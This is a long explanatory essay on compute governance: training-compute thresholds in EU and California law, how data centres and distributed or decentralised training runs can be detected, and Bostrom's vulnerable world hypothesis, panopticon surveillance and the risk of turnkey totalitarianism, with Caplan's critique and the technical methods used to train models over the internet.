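# Surveillance to detect small or distributed AI training runs, and the risk of turnkey totalitarianism

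## Training runs, thresholds and the reasons to watch small ones

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware needed to build it. The idea appeals to legislators because chips are expensive physical objects that draw a lot of electricity and sit in buildings, whereas anyone can copy data and code. Most rules of this kind impose duties or prohibitions above a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation or a size of chip cluster. A threshold has little effect unless somebody can find the people who cross it. The largest AI data centres are easy to find, but AI work on smaller clusters, across many sites or on home computers is much harder to detect. A state that wanted to catch all of it might have to watch a great many people who have nothing to do with AI.

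### How large a training run is

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data. The parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output for a given input. A language model's training data is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each batch of text, the computer calculates the model's predictions (the forward pass), works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

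The unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and two figures are enough to estimate a run's total. The derivation is in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model. On the forward pass each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since it involves two calculations of roughly that size. Two plus four makes six:

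training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula is rough and ignores some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% higher for Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 20% higher for the version with 70 billion. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces many attempted answers and learns from their scores, needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two forward passes to the usual training computation, one to generate each attempt and one through a reference copy of the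 model, which makes about ten operations per parameter per token instead of six. These differences matter little when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, except to a developer whose total falls just under a threshold.

An outsider who does not know a model's parameter count or the number of training tokens can estimate the training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act provide for both methods. One of the Commission's examples, reported by the trade site PPC Land, is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the example implies that the chips ran at about half their rated speed.

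Computing capacity is also measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, whatever make of chip supplies it. Epoch AI, the research group whose data-centre estimates appear below, compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers (its *Methodology* gives 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100), so its conversions for other makes can differ somewhat from a 16-bit comparison. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, and 1,000 would need roughly five months.

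### The thresholds in law

The AI Act sets two training-compute thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate text, speech, images or video generally counts as a general-purpose model, with an exception for specialised ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as one with systemic risk, which brings further duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the 10^25 figure remains in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, and the same article allows the Commission to change it as algorithms and hardware improve. Developers count their own compute and have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models began on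 2 August 2026, EUbusiness reported.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's legal briefing *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Large developers above the threshold must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) also lists a channel for reporting safety incidents, whistleblower protections and civil penalties.

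President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same figure, 10^26, to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill would set obligations based on what a system can do. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed no federal statute among the attempts to override state AI laws.

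| Total computation | Where the figure comes from | Time on 10,000 H100s at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU line for a general-purpose model | about 6 hours |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | about 15 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | about 23 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53; formerly Executive Order 14110 | about 234 days |

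Developers can lawfully cross one of these thresholds but must then file paperwork, so the authorities have little need to search for these training runs themselves. They would need to search harder if models below the threshold became dangerous. California's legislature recognized that possibility in a finding included in the statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

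### What a large data centre gives away

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, whose computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site of that size costs about $39 billion by Epoch's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt, and most of that is for servers and networking. Purchases on that scale leave records with chip makers, lenders and builders.

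AI data centres can also be identified in satellite images. Epoch AI distinguishes them from warehouses by looking for a combination of three features: banks of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. When its researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Written records provide details that the images lack. Diesel generators normally need air quality permits, which list their number and capacity, and the grid operator MISO has reported large new loads, many of them data centres. Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

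Analysts can also use satellite images to check what companies claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared public statements with images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that the two did not always agree. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the type and number of chips are difficult to determine from such images. Even when a data centre is visible, a training run inside it is hard to identify, because the centre can run many jobs for many customers at once and the contracts that would show who rents what are often secret.

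Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%. Epoch is one research group using mostly public sources, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better. But part of the shortfall is due to small sites. Epoch finds sites below 100 MW harder to discover, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive outline. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the cluster of 1,000 chips that could train the 70-billion-parameter model in five months would draw roughly 1.2 MW, about an eightieth of the 100 MW threshold.

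### Distributed, decentralised and merely small

A run can escape notice for reasons other than its size. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy writers confuse two arrangements that pose different problems, and they propose a separate word for each.

In distributed training, one developer trains a model across several sites that it controls. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, while xAI trained Grok 3 at one site. Developers usually split a run to get enough electricity. The largest runs need well over 100 MW, which is often easier to find across several sites than at one. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data, and the copies synchronise at intervals.

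In decentralised training, many independent owners pool their machines over the internet to train one model. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents. Their definition also requires that no central body coordinates the work, but they concede that no project has fully managed this yet. For now, the number of owners is therefore what distinguishes decentralised training in practice.

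For an inspector the difference is large. Five sites of 100 MW are nearly as conspicuous as one of 500 MW, and a single company holds the records for all of them. A decentralised run has no such company and perhaps no building worth photographing. A run that is merely small is different again: one owner may do it in one room, with nothing odd about its network traffic, and it goes unseen because it uses so little. (The categories can overlap, and compute structuring, which means splitting or reshaping a job so that each part stays below a threshold, can make a large run resemble several small ones.)

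Researchers disagree about how fast distributed training undermines compute governance. New training methods have cut the necessary communication between sites, often by a factor of 500, but Kryś and colleagues stress that they do not cut the computation, so the companies with the most chips should stay ahead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The first view seems stronger for the very largest runs, because they still need a large supply of electricity. It is less reassuring about a fixed level of capability, because algorithms become more efficient, and a model that once needed a huge data centre may later need only a modest one.

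### Policies that depend on finding small runs

A disclosure law can still work if a few developers evade it, but some proposals have much less room for error. The simplest is a ban on training above a threshold. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) recommends a global cap with tiers. Only an international institution could train above the upper limit, developers in a middle band would first have to produce evidence of safety, and everyone below that band would carry on as before. His cap is 10^24 FLOP, low enough to outlaw the 70-billion-parameter example.

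If several states agree on a ceiling for training runs, each government needs evidence that will convince the others, as well as its own police, that no one is exceeding it. Each accepts the limit on the understanding that its rivals do too, and a hidden run could give one of them a lead. Governments may not trust the evidence a state gathers about itself, so these agreements usually include inspections or shared records.

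*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most demanding version, a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere except one secure international facility. Its concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The paper argues that dangerous abilities might appear during training, so auditing the finished model is too late and control has to begin before the run does.

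Enforcement would start with member states requiring cloud companies to block training runs above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues maintain that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because the providers already track how much computing their customers use. That may be true of rented machines, but limits on cloud companies don't affect people who own their chips, so the proposal adds export controls and a "chip directory". Scientists inside the facility would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". The paper expressly leaves aside what legislation enforcement would require and whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

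In 2023 the number of outsiders to watch looked manageable. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model. But they also expect algorithms to improve, so they propose lowering the threshold over time. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 10^22 within ten years to keep that capability out of reach. Eight H100s running at half speed can do that much computation in a month, so surveillance would then have to cover university departments, small firms and some hobbyists.

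Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats as the strongest sceptic, makes the broadest objection to compute governance. He sees nothing special about the computing behind AI, so anyone who wanted to regulate all of it would have to control practically every computer and network in the world, which he considers unrealistic at best. This objection seems overstated when a rule covers thirty companies with enormous data centres, but it is more persuasive when the rule covers anyone with eight chips.

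Miotti adds that if governments cannot impose a cap immediately, they should build the infrastructure and institutions for one. Building such systems before their purpose is settled also worries critics of turnkey totalitarianism, the prospect that a future ruler would only need to switch on surveillance and control systems that others built for another purpose. Any scheme for finding small or scattered runs should therefore be judged on which runs it would actually catch and what else a government could do with it.

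## Bostrom's surveillance proposal and turnkey totalitarianism

If a dangerous technology became available to anyone with ordinary equipment, a government might have to watch everyone to prevent every misuse. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in Global Policy in 2019, gives the best-developed argument for this. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, draws most of his examples from weapons and biotechnology and mentions the dangers of AI only in passing. His argument still applies to small training runs because it describes when monitoring a few companies and their buildings would no longer be enough. He also admits that a tyrant could use the surveillance system he describes.

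### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which he puts down to luck, since humanity has not been especially careful. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

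Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough instead. Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the idea. The government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people flee the cities, the police raid homes and pay informants, and anyone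 caught with banned materials may be executed on the spot.

Nuclear controls work as well as they do because fissile material is scarce. Data-centre AI chips are scarce too, but laptops and gaming cards are widely available, more like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a condition in which states cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who break the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost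 to themselves.

He also defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on this scale. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

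There are four types of vulnerability in his scheme, which differ in who does the damage and why.

| Type | Example | How the devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people are enough |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause mass destruction |
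| Type-2b | A much worse form of global warming | Very many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A technology carries a hidden risk, and responsible people set it off by accident |

Whether a technology creates a type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen in that year that kills billions after a single release, it would count, because civilisation could not survive even one success.

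### Why AI that anyone could train would be Type-1

Bostrom's own AI example belongs to Type-2a. Developers racing to build a superintelligent machine may launch it before it is safe because they would otherwise lose the lead to someone more reckless. This describes reasonably well an industry in which only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Governments could respond with agreements among themselves and rules for those companies.

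If algorithms became so efficient that people could use hardware they already owned to train a model that would let them kill millions, roughly everyone with that hardware would have the means of mass destruction, and some of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual. This would be a Type-1 vulnerability by Bostrom's definition, although he does not draw that conclusion himself. It would arise only if the model were also extremely dangerous and defences against it were inadequate.

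AI would be a difficult case even within this type. People can copy a finished model, so a single undetected run could arm many people who never trained a model themselves. The person responsible might also be careless rather than malicious. Bostrom says accidental devastation can be seen as the limiting case of Type-1, in which no one needs to intend harm. Police who watched only suspected terrorists would miss an enthusiast who lost control of an experiment.

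A short calculation shows why Bostrom wants extremely reliable policing. If the authorities have a 99% chance of catching each forbidden run, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With a thousand attempts, it is above 99.99%, and the authorities would have to catch 99.99% of runs to bring it back down to about 10%. Ordinary law enforcement does not come close to that rate for any common offence, and a regime that achieved it would need to monitor nearly everything.

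### The four possible responses

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, make policing far more effective, or establish effective global governance. He dismisses a general halt to invention as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. But he supports "differential technological development", delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can delay a threat, and the protection may sometimes arrive first. It cannot help much if destruction has a permanent advantage over defence.

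Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives. Nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to cause devastation with a future technology. It might be one or many thousands, so he treats each order of magnitude as equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people lowers it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, that is 5% to 10% of the range, which matches the reduction in risk he considers plausible.

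Controls on materials and equipment are another option, and Bostrom thinks they work well against some threats. They fail when the ingredients are already widely available. Chip export controls and registries are measures of this kind, so their value depends on how long dangerous training continues to need specialized chips.

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom says that policing would require states to monitor citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. Their success would depend on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether the police can distinguish it from lawful activity. Training runs tend to take weeks or months, which would give police more time to intervene. But much of the activity is invisible to a passer-by, and the same machines could be used for lawful scientific work.

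Bostrom calls for global governance because a single gap might be fatal. If a pathogen could kill billions, he writes, it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse to control its citizens, including a state whose constitution protects privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A global institution could compel it to comply. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower that could impose the scheme in an emergency would also be enough.

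### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison designed so that a guard can observe any inmate at any time. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other signs of what the wearer is doing.

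When the software flags something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", an office complex staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, and may speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors already cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both software and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system.

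The notes also contain some variations. In one, a hundred randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymised recording and vote on whether to pass it to the authorities, with ten votes being enough. In another, the state would require tags only for a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". This would spare most people, but it depends on knowing in advance who is dangerous, and the state would have no obvious reason to list a hobbyist training a model at home.

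Bostrom's cost figure is tentative. He says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1% of world output. He doesn't break the figure down into equipment, software and staff. For 7.7 billion people, roughly the population in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, so the claim holds only if world output exceeds $108 trillion. He thinks the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

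The panopticon would detect some AI work that no satellite or cloud company could. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, since they could observe what people type and what appears on their screens. But the tag monitors a person, and a training run can continue for weeks after that person has left the room. The software would have to recognise when somebody starts a forbidden run, among everything else people do on computers. A monitoring system attached to the chips would track the relevant activity much more directly and record far less of everyone's private life.

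He suggests that societies might drift into something close to this because each step is convenient, or might build it in a hurry after a disaster. He expects that if several great cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such unmistakable warnings, the political will to build it might never appear.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

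Bostrom thinks it would be risky to wait for a specific threat before building a surveillance system, because the system would take many years to build and the warning might last only hours or days. He imagines a biology laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it for mass destruction. So he raises the possibility of developing the means for intrusive surveillance and rapid interception in advance, but at first using them far less than their full extent would allow.

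Bostrom accepts that even a system on standby would have some of the drawbacks of real social control, and that it may make oppression more likely. He quotes a 2013 passage by Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in homes, which officials switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez writes that officials might respect the law scrupulously for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give too much power to any later officials who turned them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom then warns that developing a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". The American whistleblowers William Binney and Edward Snowden had each given a similar warning before him, also using the word "turnkey".

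Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would receive only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks that cryptography, machine learning and well-designed institutions might produce a system that does its official job and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely this is in practice. In a note he lists ways it could go wrong: people might subvert the project while building it, design flaws might appear after years of normal operation, and other countries might copy the surveillance without the democratic safeguards.

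These protections seem more useful against a corrupt official than against a ruler who can replace everyone with a veto. They also conflict with the reason for building the system early. If a threat leaves only hours to respond, every extra permission uses up some of that time, so a government that expects such emergencies will want a way to skip the permissions.

Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it preempts a cruder one that a frightened government would otherwise begin in a crisis. He adds that even if the risk rose overall, it might be worth accepting in return for protection against Type-1 threats. The first argument depends on politicians being satisfied with the careful system when the crisis comes. They might equally expand it, and the existing cameras would make that quicker.

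Bostrom claims only to give a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He expressly declines to judge the overall balance, so he is not recommending the panopticon. He suggests that in practice it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of biological equipment. Critics have sometimes missed these qualifications. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, but when a reader objected, its author agreed that the wording had been sloppy.

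### How many people would want to do it

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another essay on the same forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, but with a Type-1 vulnerability very few may be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is both willing and impossible to deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He also points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, no such group has possessed a nuclear weapon, which suggests that the difficulty of getting one has held them back more than a lack of willing people.

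The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything similar. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they focus on unlikely extremes. A black ball would be a break with the past, so the lack of a trend is only weak evidence against one. But Hanson's point does mean that any probability assigned to the hypothesis is a guess.

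The forum essay also questions whether technological development has to continue. Stopping is a serious alternative for AI, since some proposals would halt only one branch of research. But a halt on dangerous training would have to be enforced, and if small runs became dangerous, the enforcers would face the same problem of finding them and the same accusation of preparing the way for tyranny.

### A surveillance state that never ends

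The economist Bryan Caplan had argued eleven years earlier that measures to prevent a catastrophe could do more harm than the catastrophe itself. His chapter "The totalitarian threat" appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake their citizens as well as rule them, and by the estimates he cites they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Most of these regimes lasted only a few decades. *Stable totalitarianism*, a forum essay, uses the term for a regime that would keep power for centuries or millennia.

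Caplan thinks past regimes were short-lived in good part because of chance. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, even though millions had starved under them. Their systems softened when new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the harm. Those leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from learning this by closing its borders, but then it would fall behind its rivals and might eventually be conquered. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without that risk.

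Caplan therefore considers political unification a greater danger than surveillance. Better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out, he says, but would probably not make totalitarianism last longer, because such regimes were already secure against ordinary citizens. They feared instead the secret sceptic who rises through the party. He worries more about technologies that could expose private doubts, such as brain scans, and about longer lifespans that would spare a dictator the problem of succession. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, by contrast describes a stable global tyranny "empowered by future mass surveillance" as an existential risk in itself.

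Caplan's reassurance is less convincing about the freedom tag than it was about the two-way television screens in Orwell's *1984*. Officials would presumably wear tags too, unless they exempted themselves. A sceptic who never spoke would remain hidden, but one who looked for allies, as Khrushchev and Gorbachev both had to, would do so within range of a microphone while software interpreted every conversation. Caplan's point about unification also applies directly to Bostrom's argument, since Bostrom wants some means of compelling every state to take part.

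Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan agreed that any world government would begin democratically, but replied that if it later decayed, no free countries would remain outside it as a safety valve. He added that totalitarian regimes are bad at noticing danger because subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Such regimes can be very good at dealing with a danger once they take it seriously, and Caplan cited the speed with which the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb.

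In a blog post about the book, Econlib (2008) reprinted Caplan's warning that those who want countries to unite against global threats should at least consider that "unification itself" may be "the greater threat". But Caplan also says in the post that he has never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, and that readers who fear for their own future because of his chapter are taking him too seriously.

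### Narrower measures

Milan Ćirković, the astronomer who edited the book with Bostrom, has proposed two measures that stop well short of mass surveillance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects to treating invention as a blind draw. He argues that researchers could map the possible technologies and their connections, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who repairs a car without monitoring all of its thousands of parts because he knows which ones tend to fail. The methods he mentions include patent analysis, surveys of experts and computer simulation. He concedes that a comprehensive map is a long way off.

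For AI, such a map would try to establish which abilities are dangerous and how much computation they need, so that a government could watch only the training runs that might produce them. But a good map would also help the people it is meant to stop. Bostrom warns in a note that risk assessment can itself create risk by producing hazardous information.

Ćirković's other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, partly by resisting totalitarianism. He calls the radicalising effect of oppression the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If oppression radicalises people, surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to control, and governments might respond with more surveillance. This is plausible, but Ćirković's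 main evidence is the novel, which he offers as a scenario, and he does not estimate the size of the effect. He also concedes in a note that something like the panopticon might be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

### An expected-value comparison

Caplan similarly concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. The disagreement is therefore partly about numbers. People usually compare such risks by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. For example, Caplan calculates in a post on Econlib that if a life is worth $10 million, exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death has an expected cost of $70 billion.

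For surveillance, let Δp be the amount by which it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and C the harm of that catastrophe. Let Δq be the amount by which it raises the probability of lasting tyranny, and T the harm of that tyranny. Even without counting the running costs and the everyday loss of privacy, surveillance pays only if

Δp × C > Δq × T

Caplan offers some guesses for the right-hand side. He puts the probability that a totalitarian world government emerges within the next thousand years, and then lasts at least another thousand, at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. None of these estimates directly measures the effect of surveillance. But suppose that a worldwide panopticon required a world government, and so raised the risk from 5% to 25%. Suppose also, for illustration, that the chance of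 a Type-1 catastrophe over the same period would otherwise be 30%, and that the panopticon would reduce that chance by 80%.

The system would then remove 24 percentage points of catastrophe risk and add 20 points of tyranny risk. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the system would be narrowly worthwhile. Each row of the table below changes one of these guesses and keeps the others. Values are in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

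| Change to the guesses | Expected harm removed | Expected harm added | Does surveillance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 20 | Yes |
| It prevents 60% of the catastrophe risk | 18 | 20 | No |
| The catastrophe risk was only 20% | 16 | 20 | No |
| Tyranny is 1.5 times as bad as the catastrophe | 24 | 30 | No |
| Without it, countries would stay separate (0.1% risk of tyranny) | 24 | 24.9 | No |
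| It raises the risk of tyranny to 15% | 24 | 10 | Yes |
| Tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe | 24 | 10 | Yes |

Nobody can estimate any of these quantities well enough to distinguish between the rows. The relative harm is especially uncertain. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes a disaster that kills 15% of humanity, after which the survivors might rebuild within a few generations. A thousand-year tyranny could easily be worse, and Caplan wonders whether an endless one would be worse than extinction. The low bar for devastation therefore makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also weakens the case for risking permanent tyranny to prevent devastation.

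The table makes the panopticon look too good by comparing it only with doing nothing. Suppose that controls on chips and large computing customers could prevent 60% of the catastrophe risk while adding only one percentage point of tyranny risk. Moving from those controls to the panopticon would then remove another 6 points of catastrophe risk and add another 19 points of tyranny risk. On those figures, the panopticon would still be better than doing nothing, but it would be worse than the controls unless the catastrophe were more than three times as bad as the tyranny.

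## Models trained over the internet

Bostrom's case for watching everybody would apply to AI only if people could train dangerous models without a large data centre. Decentralised training is the best-documented attempt to train models without one. Since 2024, several start-ups have used it to train language models on machines belonging to dozens or hundreds of separate owners. The largest finished run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model but only about a two-hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

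### Why training usually needs fast links

A big run divides its work among thousands of chips. In one common arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. Each group calculates its own gradients, which give the direction and size of the adjustment to every parameter. The groups then average their gradients before any group takes the next step, so that their copies stay identical. They exchange gradients at every step, and a full set is about as large as the model.

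Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compare connection speeds. Chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Ordinary internet links carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers. For a model with billions of parameters, a single exchange over a home upload link would take tens of minutes, while a data centre can finish the whole training step in under a second.

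*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives an example of how slowly a large model would train over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its developer updated them about 235,000 times. At 32 bits per parameter over a 60-megabit-per-second upload link, each exchange would take about eight days. With one exchange per update, the run would last about 5,000 years.

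Ordinary training also has to wait for its slowest machine. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty chips or memory. Staff in a data centre can replace the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy. Restarting this way works badly with strangers' computers, which may drop out every few minutes.

### Training alone, then sharing an update

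Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. All sites begin a round with the same parameters, θ. Site i trains on its own share of the data and ends the round with slightly different parameters, θ_i. It then sends only the difference, and the sites combine their differences into a single update:

θ_new = θ − α × average of (θ − θ_i)

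The number α sets the size of the update. If it is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also carries part of each update forward into the next round, a technique called momentum. Every site then starts again from θ_new. With eight workers, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, although the two methods are not mathematically the same.

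Later methods also shrink the update itself. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Participants saved what they had not sent and added it to their next update. They also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data.

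These methods still require every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out small machines. Pluralis Research, the start-up behind *Agora*, instead divides the model's layers among participants, so that each machine performs one stage of the calculation and passes the result on. It compresses the data passed between stages by a factor of about 100. This arrangement suits large models because, as layers get wider, the data passed between stages grows in proportion to the width but the computation grows with its square, so the machines spend relatively less time waiting for the network.

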